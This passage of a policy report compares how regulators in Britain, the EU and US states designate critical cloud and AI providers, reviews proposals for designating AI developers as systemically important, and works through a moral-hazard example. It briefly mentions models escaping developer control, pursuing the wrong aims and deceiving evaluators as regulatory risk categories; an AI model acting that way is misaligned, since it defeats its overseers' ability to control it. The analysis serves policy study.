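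The Treasury designates a legal entity, but the regulators oversee only the entity's services that matter to the financial system as a whole. The designation of Google's European cloud company therefore does not give the Bank of England oversight of Google's AI research.

The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* says a designated company must manage the risks to its important services and communicate promptly with regulators and clients during a major incident. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can require the company to test itself against severe scenarios, assess its own compliance and accept a review by an outside expert. The rules also require the company to prepare to end a service in an orderly way and to help clients who need to move elsewhere. This resembles a bank's living will, but it protects the service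 and does not deal with the company's debts, and the rules impose no capital surcharge.

If a company breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly or, in a serious case, limit the services it can provide to financial firms. They would find it hard to impose such limits on a company that banks cannot operate without.

A company leaves the regime only when the Treasury removes its designation, generally on the regulators' recommendation. Designation doesn't depend on a score, so a company could not escape it by shrinking for a few days in December, as some banks did to lower their scores. Financial firms would have to rely on the company less or find substitutes.

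### Nine British designations

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Oracle's British company, Microsoft's Irish one, and the Amazon and Google companies that sell cloud services in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

On 17 November the Treasury designated five more companies (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock supplies Aladdin, a platform that institutions use to manage investments, and Bloomberg supplies financial data. Bottomline and Form3 provide payment technology, and Broadridge provides systems for processing trades and communicating with investors. The designated BlackRock and Bloomberg entities are American, so a foreign headquarters would not protect OpenAI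 or Anthropic from designation.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, but they are on the list as cloud providers. Amazon's designation might still give some protection to a bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud. If the regulators considered that service important enough, they could press Amazon to prepare for losing access to Claude. They could not make Anthropic keep supplying it, and they have no similar power over a service that a bank buys directly from Anthropic.

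On 20 January, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that examines financial policy, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), which recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank of England rejected the Committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

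The Committee welcomed the July designations. It added that the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms as finance uses more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). By early December the Treasury had acted on the part of the January recommendation about cloud providers, but had not designated any company whose main business is AI.

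Designating an AI developer could be slow, judging by the history of the cloud designations. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, began monitoring dependence on cloud providers in 2018 and concluded in 2021 that the risk called for more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations came 18 months later. An AI developer's designation should take much less than eight years because the regulators can now use the same law and rules. But even a six-month procedure is slow compared with the growth of Anthropic, whose number of large customers rose about twelvefold in a single year.

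In *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*, Radmore summarises what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others told MPs. The biggest providers expected to be designated and supported the regime, though they warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller providers, and some that did not focus on finance, did not expect to qualify. The four companies designated in July publicly welcomed the decision, whereas MetLife challenged its designation in court. One difference is that MetLife faced the prospect of new capital requirements and supervision of its whole group.

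A company may also hope that designation will look like a seal of approval, but the government has tried to prevent this. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible for financial services, wrote to the Treasury Committee on 10 July that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability of the services" (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026). The test for designation is how much harm a disruption would cause, so a supplier with frequent faults can meet it as easily as a dependable one. The regulators' rules also forbid a designated company from suggesting that the regulators have endorsed it.

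In the letter, Blake also reminded financial firms that they remain responsible for their suppliers. A bank cannot excuse a weak emergency plan by pointing out that regulators oversee its cloud provider.

Designated companies may soon have to pay for their oversight. On 24 November the three regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They also requested income figures from the designated companies and from any others that think they are likely to be designated. The consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

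### The EU's list of technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks. It also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate critical technology suppliers. They published their first list on 18 November 2025, with 19 companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The authorities start with registers in which every financial firm records its technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). These registers give them part of the sector-wide view that Shelby considers necessary for detecting shared dependence. They can show that 50 banks use the same supplier, but may not show which of those banks have cut the staff who could take over if the service stopped.

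DORA has four criteria for designating a supplier: how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its clients are, how much they rely on it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. The last criterion is the substitutability test that international bodies proposed for banks in 2009. None of the criteria concerns the supplier's own debts or profits.

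Designated suppliers must analyse their risks every year, report to the authorities and accept on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The law firm estimated that about 30 people would supervise them at the start of operations in 2026, fewer than two for each supplier. The supervisors issue recommendations, and if a supplier ignores them, national authorities can as a last resort tell financial firms to stop using that supplier. The authorities renew the list every year, so a supplier can drop off when it no longer meets the criteria. A company can also volunteer for designation.

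Being on the list has not prevented serious outages. In October 2026 a fault at Google Cloud disrupted many European financial firms for several hours, and in November a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours, according to Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026). Both companies had been on the list for about a year, but supervision had barely started, and nobody can say whether the outages would have been longer without it.

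AI developers may soon join the technology providers overseen under DORA. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said in early December that AI companies had shown interest in joining the system and that he expected them to meet the criteria. Patricia Dunne, a director at Ireland's central bank, said everyone in the field expects an AI company to be on the list sooner or later, Portfolio reports. These are only forecasts, but Andries helps to run the regime, and AI companies could be added without changing the law.

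### What "systemic risk" means in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses the term "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. It applies the term to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The Act classes a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must come from these capabilities and be able to spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

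Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act relies on a rough substitute. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For most language models, a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

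A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation if there are new reasons.

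When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it can consider how many people and companies use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is the Act's closest equivalent to the tests for banks and cloud providers, but the number of users indicates how far a harmful model's effects could spread. The Act includes no test of whether those users could cope without the model.

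The Act's duties mainly address dangerous capabilities. Developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, names four risks to examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to hold capital, keep their services running or plan for bankruptcy.

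A developer whose model is large enough therefore has to meet all these duties, even if it has plenty of money and only one customer. A small model that every bank in Europe used to approve payments would be exempt unless the Commission designated it. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, although that would interrupt its service.

The computing threshold is fixed, unlike a bank's score, which is relative. Any number of models can pass 10²⁵ operations, and more do so as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and will probably have to if the category is to stay limited to the most advanced models.

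In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the main package of amendments that EU lawmakers debated in 2026. Its best-known changes would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Commission's proposal did not change the 10²⁵ presumption or the Commission's power to designate models. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

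Britain has no comparable law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists gaps in Britain's rules for the most advanced AI, including a lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, require incident reports, and stop something dangerous. British regulators can examine how Amazon would recover from a data-centre fire, but they have no equivalent power to examine a new AI model before its release.

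### Thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

All these developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

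SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve particular dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A long outage at OpenAI might cost businesses more than $1 billion without meeting this definition.

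The revenue threshold spares small developers the extra paperwork but has little to do with how many people depend on a company. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times the threshold, and OpenAI's was about 26 times. Neither would give up billions of dollars in sales to avoid publishing a safety plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than eight minutes of Anthropic's current revenue. The law therefore gives a large developer far less reason to limit its size than a capital surcharge gives a bank, and it probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

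New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally wanted to cover developers based on their spending on computing. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill in December 2025, the state adopted criteria close to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million.

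New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee these developers. The office's staff will therefore work alongside people who know how to examine a company's solvency. Under the Act, the office will examine developers' safety plans and incident reports, but it will have no power to impose capital requirements.

President Donald Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the thresholds in California and New York stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. Earlier in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

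### Export controls and a voluntary accord

The federal government has intervened against particular models without designating their developers. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the chair of the Federal Reserve and the heads of systemically important banks to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that financial institutions feared advanced models could expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Banks make about 887,000 transfers a day through one of these systems, Fedwire, and private alternatives cannot handle them all.

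Bessent then helped shape Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Mythos and its consumer version, Fable. In late June, Anthropic was still negotiating how to bring both models back online.

The government's actions interrupted a leading developer's service for reasons unrelated to the developer's finances or equipment. Companies planning for the loss of a model therefore have to allow for government action as well as bankruptcy and technical faults, and they may struggle to predict it. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*,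 2026). A designation regime with a published test and a right to respond would give a developer more warning, though the government might have to act on a secret security threat in less than six months.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from named companies. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

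The accord names individual companies, as designation does, but only those that agreed to be named. Nvidia is included although it mainly sells chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which British and EU authorities consider critical to finance, are missing. The commitments Reuters describes cover safety and internal controls, but not financial reserves or a plan to keep services running if a company fails.

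## Who proposes designating AI developers, and by what test?

No government has yet designated an AI developer as systemically important, meaning that its failure would do wide damage. Legal scholars, researchers and an investment manager have proposed such designations, but they disagree about what to measure. Some would use computing power, while others would look at how many businesses depend on a company and how easily they could replace it. Few of the proposals say who should decide which developers to designate.

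Two rival plans would also single out the leading developers, one by their research spending and the other through an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Both are justified by the dangers of the work, so neither requires a finding that a firm is too important to fail.

### A council for technology firms

The most detailed proposal predates the current concern with AI developers. In *Systemically Important Technology*, Kevin Werbach and David Zaring called for a federal law letting officials designate "systemically important network institutions". Their test uses three of FSOC's six factors: size, interconnectedness and substitutability. Officials could measure size by gross revenue. They could judge interconnectedness by mapping which companies supply which others and looking for those at the centre. They would assess substitutability by finding out how quickly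 and easily a company's clients could move to a competitor.

Like the Basel Committee's score for banks, the core of the test leaves out how likely a failure is.

The procedure also follows FSOC's. Officials would start with a simple threshold, such as a number of users or the combined value of a company's clients. They would then request information from the companies above it and invite them to argue their case. Officials would have to revisit their decisions as the market changed.

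A new Technology Stability Oversight Council would run the process. Its members would include the heads of the agencies for communications, consumer protection and cybersecurity, with the Federal Reserve as the link to FSOC. Werbach and Zaring thought FSOC knew too little about technology and a single new agency would quarrel with existing ones over jurisdiction.

They hoped to keep the council out of politics by drawing members of both parties from independent agencies and by not giving the chair to an appointee close to the president. That safeguard is now weaker because, as Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas also considers multi-agency committees such as FSOC cumbersome. MetLife's case supports this view. The company sent FSOC more than 21,000 pages of material, and the final stage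 of FSOC's review took 17 months.

### Why GoDaddy might qualify and Google might not

Werbach and Zaring drew on a study by RAND, a research institute, that mapped dependence between American companies. The study used company filings, which must disclose any customer that provides more than 10 percent of revenue. RAND then estimated how much the whole economy would lose if each company's revenue unexpectedly fell by 1 percent.

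Amazon ranked first, with an estimated loss of $77 billion. But GoDaddy, which registers website names, ranked first when losses were compared with each company's revenue. A 1 percent fall in its revenue would cost the economy an estimated $4 billion. Few people would call GoDaddy a technology giant, but millions of businesses need a working web address.

Google, by contrast, might escape designation, because most people could open another map within minutes if Google Maps stopped working. Werbach and Zaring also left Facebook and Twitter off their list of candidates, because losing touch with friends does less economic harm than losing access to money. Their list includes the big cloud providers, Zoom, the payment company Stripe, and Workday, which sells personnel software.

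They acknowledge that a small company might escape designation however many others rely on it, because size is one of the test's three factors. Whether GoDaddy qualifies would depend on how much weight the council gave to size, and they don't set the weights. They also leave open whether to judge a conglomerate as a whole or by its parts. For example, Amazon's cloud business probably matters more to the economy than its shop. British law deals with this by designating a legal entity but overseeing only its important services.

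Most of their figures date from 2021 and 2022, and their candidates include no AI developers. Under their criteria, Anthropic would resemble Stripe more than Facebook, because businesses build its models into their own products. OpenAI has a huge consumer audience, but it too now earns most of its revenue from businesses.

But RAND's method would miss much of this dependence. No customer provides more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the filings RAND used would reveal almost none of its thousands of large customers. The filings would be better at showing which suppliers depend on Anthropic. A council would need to collect its own data from customers.

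This proposal follows the post-2008 model more closely than any of the others, but its designers call it something of a thought experiment. They concede that financial panics, in which sound firms fail along with bad ones, have causes specific to finance. New York's Department of Financial Services had already suggested such a council in 2020, to designate social media companies, after hackers took over prominent Twitter accounts. The department will also house the state's new AI office.

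### Jensen's 5 percent

Greg Jensen of Bridgewater proposes a much simpler test based on a company's share of computing power. According to *Greg Jensen*, Bridgewater's page about his work, he told the technology news site The Information on 17 September 2026 that the largest holders of AI computing power should face regulation like that of systemically important banks. According to 杨's Chinese account of the interview, *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, Jensen would regulate any company with more than a certain share of American or global computing power, and offered 5 percent as an example. He would also consider capping how much one company may hold, much as some financial markets limit the size of a single trader's position. The account mentions no authority that would make the designations.

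His reason is that a few companies control a resource that everyone needs to train and run AI models. This is partly a worry about power, which competition law also addresses. The worry after Lehman's collapse was instead about the damage that a failing firm does to others.

The comparison with banks is also looser than it sounds, because Jensen's test uses only an equivalent of size, while the Basel Committee scores banks on other categories too. A bank with 5 percent of the sample's total exposures would score 500 for size. Size makes up a fifth of the overall score, so this would add 100 points, and the bank would still need 30 more from other categories to reach the cut-off of 130.

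Unlike a fixed amount of computing power, a percentage share doesn't become outdated as chips improve. No more than 19 companies could ever each hold over 5 percent of the world total. A share of American computing power would be a lower threshold than the same share of global computing power. If the United States had 70 percent of the world's capacity, 5 percent of the American total would be only 3.5 percent of the global one, and more companies would qualify.

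It matters even more whether the test counts the computing power a company owns or the computing power it uses. An ownership test would probably cover Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but miss Anthropic, which rents nearly all its computing power. A test of use could cover Anthropic and OpenAI, but officials would have to decide whether a rented chip counts towards the renter's share, the owner's or both.

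Jensen has a financial interest in the subject. He was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA*, and Bridgewater invests in markets that AI strongly affects. It isn't obvious whether this interest favors designation. A test of ownership would apply mainly to the developers' landlords and larger competitors. But according to CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn*, he and his fellow investment chiefs warned clients in July that government regulation could reduce returns on AI investment and unsettle the boom. He also seems genuinely alarmed. In September he said on a Bloomberg podcast that history suggests governments will do nothing until AI starts killing people.

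### Duties that grow with a company's importance

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explained early on why reliance on one model could endanger the wider economy. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies adapt for their own products. If many industries build on the same one, they inherit its errors. For example, a model that misjudged consumer demand because of gender stereotypes could lead many manufacturers to produce too much of some goods and too little of others. Attackers could also tamper with the model's training data.

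A third danger is that the developer can cut off a customer whenever it likes, and may want to once it starts competing with that customer. Businesses that depend on the model might then have to close, even if the developer is solvent and the model works properly.

Vipra and Korinek concluded that governments should keep the market open to new competitors and hold existing developers to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities. Utility regulation long predates the 2008 financial crisis. Governments impose strict rules on an electricity network because its customers have no other supplier, whether or not its collapse would bring down other companies. This is a reason to treat an indispensable developer differently, but it does not by itself show which developers are indispensable.

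Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite that work and connect it to the rules for G-SIBs. They suggest that society might impose obligations that increase with a company's systemic importance, so that no company becomes too big to fail or gains excessive influence over important processes. They point to the Basel Committee's buckets, including the empty top one, as a precedent. They make the suggestion in a single sentence and name neither a measure of importance nor an authority to apply it.

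The reasoning behind the proposal is more developed. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A society stays in control partly because its many institutions make different mistakes at different times, and it loses that protection if they all rely on a few similar models. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

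That figure shows concentration, but not how well customers would cope if one of the three developers stopped providing service. A business might buy all its AI from one developer and still be able to switch to another within a week.

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a formal category, the "Systemically Important AI Institution". A developer could qualify because of its models' capabilities, its concentration of computing power or how much other systems rely on it. In the United States, two Commerce Department offices would coordinate the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, would receive reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models. Neither can currently force developers to report incidents, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary trial.

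He concentrates on models that developers use inside their own companies, where most existing rules do not reach. To estimate how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong aims, he proposes this formula:

effective compute at risk = training computing × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, and the most widely deployed model in the industry has a reach of 1. Suppose model A took 10²⁶ operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5. The product is 4 × 10²⁵. Model B, which is older and simpler, took 10²⁵ operations and has an autonomy of 0.1, but it is the most widely deployed model, so its reach is 1. Its product is 10²⁴, one-fortieth of model A's.

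Model A is probably more dangerous if it misbehaves, but an outage of model B might disrupt more businesses, and that counts for almost nothing in the formula. This is because the factors are multiplied, so one very low value makes the whole result low. The Basel Committee averages its categories, so a bank can score zero in one and still make the list. The formula assesses individual models, while designation would depend on a developer's whole footprint. Still, a regulator that relied heavily on such results would be looking for dangerous models and could overlook indispensable services.

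Nagaraj and Lee, the Federal Reserve economists, want financial authorities to designate foundation model providers as critical third parties rather than create a new category. The authorities would use three criteria from existing schemes: how much the service matters to financial firms, how easily firms could replace it, and how heavily they rely on the same provider. None of these depends on how capable the model is. Nagaraj and Lee find the case for designation compelling because a shared model becomes a more valuable target with every firm that adopts it.

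This proposal would be the easiest to carry out in Britain and the EU, which already have the laws it needs. The closest American instrument that Nagaraj and Lee identify is the Bank Service Company Act, which lets bank regulators examine companies that provide services to banks. The proposal's drawback is that it would not cover a developer that hospitals relied on heavily but banks did not, because financial authorities oversee only finance.

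### Regulating developers for the risks of their work

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, proposes covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A legislature would write the threshold into law, and any company above it would automatically have to comply. No council would need to predict what would happen if the company failed, so the test could cover a developer that is dangerous but not indispensable.

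They also drew on financial regulation, but for a different reason from Werbach and Zaring. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it doesn't normally become more dangerous after leaving the factory if its maker changes something. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank changes how it operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since their models and methods change constantly. Some dangers also lie outside the models, since a developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

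They criticize thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California's legislature had proposed that year. Counting the operations is also difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

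A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, so that they could stay outside the law. Research spending is easier to verify. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and only five to ten American firms work at this level. The more serious problem, as Ball and Ramakrishnan admit, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend much less.

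The FINRA plan would give the industry a role in regulation. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that American stockbrokers pay for and must obey. It writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google backed an industry-supported body under federal oversight that would set safety standards for the most advanced models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Scott Bessent had helped develop.

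*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes Google's proposal, under which developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell the model in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies would fund their own evaluators. The same conflict of interest discredited credit-rating agencies in 2008, after banks had paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

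Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, would require every American company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations to join. He would use designation only to bring in companies that had clearly organised themselves to avoid the rules. The government supervisor would control the threshold, because members would pay for the rules and vote on them. Bessent reportedly favours the SEC as supervisor. Thomas prefers to build one around CAISI, which has more technical expertise.

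A FINRA-style body for AI would be closer to licensing than to designation. FINRA's rules apply even to small brokers whose collapse few people would notice, and an AI version would treat a new developer with a powerful model and no customers much as it would treat Anthropic. The approach also fits Bessent's view of FSOC, since he prefers market-wide rules to singling out individual firms. The September White House accord doesn't require such a body.

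### Which companies each test would catch

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before passing SB 53, distinguishes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, its spending on a model, the model's properties and the model's effects once people use it. The proposals above draw on all four, and the choice among them would greatly change which companies are designated.

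| Test | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing above 10²⁶ operations | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Smaller models that many firms share |
| Over 5 percent of computing power, by ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic, which rents its chips |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | All the leading developers, even one without customers | A cheaply trained model in wide use |
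| Revenue | Anthropic, OpenAI and, thanks to advertising, Google and Meta | Small infrastructure firms and developers of free models |
| Number of users | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Developers whose models people use unknowingly in other products |
| Substitutability | Any supplier whose clients have no fallback | A famous developer whose customers can easily switch |

Training computing and research spending are best suited to finding developers whose models could cause widespread harm. They are poor measures of how much others depend on a developer. A company that spent $2 billion on a model and never released it would meet both tests, even though its bankruptcy would not disrupt any customers.

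Revenue is easy to check, and existing laws use it to spare small developers. But it is a crude measure of systemic importance, because customers may pay a great deal for something they could replace. It also misses free models, because many businesses that use them pay the developer nothing. If such a developer went bankrupt, its customers could keep running the copies they had already downloaded, but any dangerous flaw in the model would remain in those copies.

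A count of users roughly indicates a model's reach, but a student who asks for help with an essay counts the same as a bank that uses the model to screen payments. The count can also be far too low. When another company builds Claude into its product, Anthropic may count one customer even though thousands of businesses rely on the model.

Substitutability is the test most closely related to service interruption, the harm for which the evidence is strongest today. It is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on whether each customer has kept a workable fallback.

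Even accurate answers from every customer could mislead a regulator. Suppose three developers handle 40, 30 and 30 percent of all requests, and each is using 90 percent of its capacity. Every customer of the largest developer could honestly report being able to switch within a day. But if that developer stopped, the other two would have room for less than 7 percent of all requests, about a sixth of those it had handled. To apply the test properly, the regulator would need to know the rivals' spare capacity as well as customers' plans.

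## Would designation make AI developers take more risk?

Designation would push an AI developer towards more financial risk if it convinced lenders that the state would rescue the company, and if no rule made the owners put more of their own money at stake. It would probably have less effect on how carefully a developer guards against harm from its models. That depends more on competition and on the fact that no company can lose more than it has.

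### One firm and two projects

An example shows how the prospect of a rescue can change a firm's choice. A firm with no money of its own must borrow 100 to carry out one of two projects. The interest rate is zero, so lenders only want to get 100 back on average. They can see which project the firm picks.

The safe project always pays 115. The risky project pays 160 with a probability of 0.6 and 30 otherwise, which is 108 on average. The safe project is therefore better for society.

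If nobody expects a rescue, lenders to the safe project ask for 100 and the owners keep 15. Lenders to the risky project will get only 30 if it fails, so they ask for a higher repayment, R, to make up for that:

0.6 × R + 0.4 × 30 = 100, so R = 146.67

The owners would keep 13.33 if the risky project succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 8, so they choose the safe project and its profit of 15.

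Now suppose everyone is certain that the government will pay the lenders whatever the firm cannot. Lenders ask for 100 whichever project the firm picks. The risky project now gives the owners 60 with probability 0.6, or 36 on average, so they switch to it. Taxpayers pay 70 with probability 0.4, an expected cost of 28. The risky project still earns only 8 on average, and the owners' other 28 comes from taxpayers.

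A much smaller chance of rescue is enough to change the decision. If p is the probability that the government pays the lenders in full after a failure, they ask for:

R = (88 + 12p) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4p)

When p is one in six, R is 135 and the owners expect 15 from either project. If p is any higher, they choose the risky one. Lenders can therefore think a rescue is unlikely and still charge too little to deter the owners from the risky project.

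Owners behave more cautiously when they have their own money in the project. If they put in an amount E and a rescue is certain, they borrow only 100 − E, and the risky project gives them an expected profit of:

0.6 × (60 + E) − E = 36 − 0.4E

They still expect 15 from the safe project. Once E is more than 52.5, they prefer the safe project even though the lenders face no risk.

| Chance of rescue | Owners' own money | Repayment on the risky project | Owners' expected profit from it | Taxpayers' expected cost | Owners choose |
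|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 146.67 | 8 | 0 | Safe |
| 1 in 6 | 0 | 135 | 15 | 7 | Either |
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 117.50 | 25.50 | 17.50 | Risky |
| Certain | 0 | 100 | 36 | 28 | Risky |
| Certain | 52.5 | 47.50 | 15 | 7 | Either |

In every row, the owners' expected profit from the risky project is 8 plus the taxpayers' expected cost. Without that subsidy, the safe project earns 7 more than the risky one, so the firm switches to the risky project when the expected subsidy is greater than 7.

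### What carries over to AI

The firm in the example borrows most or all of the money it needs, while Anthropic has raised most of its money from shareholders. Bank rescues have usually protected lenders much better than shareholders, so the prospect of a rescue should help a developer less if it relies on shares. But a developer's suppliers are in much the same position as lenders. Anthropic's reserves cover only about a quarter of what it has promised to spend, so a company that leases chips to Anthropic could accept a lower rent if it believed that the government would keep Anthropic paying.

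Lenders to an AI developer also see less than the lenders in the example, because they can read a data centre contract but can't easily tell whether the developer has cut its safety tests short. When lenders can't see which project a firm chooses, it may take the risky one even if nobody expects a rescue. If lenders asked to be repaid only 100, the owners would switch to the risky project and expect to receive 36. Lenders foresee this and ask for 146.67, which the safe project can never repay. Some of the risk-taking that critics blame on guarantees would therefore happen without them.

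Not all risk-taking is wasteful. If the risky project paid 180 when it succeeded, it would be worth 120 on average, and the owners would choose it without help from the state. Many investors in AI believe they are backing such a project, and they may be right.

The example also leaves out harm to people other than owners, lenders and taxpayers, which could be the largest harm in the case of AI developers.

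### Harms larger than the company

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines why companies take too little care over rare disasters, using AI developers as the main case. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it doesn't have enough assets to compensate everyone it harms. Its owners can lose no more than the company itself, so they have too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds what the company is worth.

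Suppose a developer has $200 billion of assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $3 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $30 billion a year. If the accident would bankrupt the developer, its owners' expected loss is only $2 billion a year in assets. They would refuse to spend $5 billion a year on a precaution that prevented the accident, even though it would be worth $30 billion a year to society.

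Trout assessed which developers have this problem by asking which could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, and many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay by raising more money, unless the accident scared off investors.

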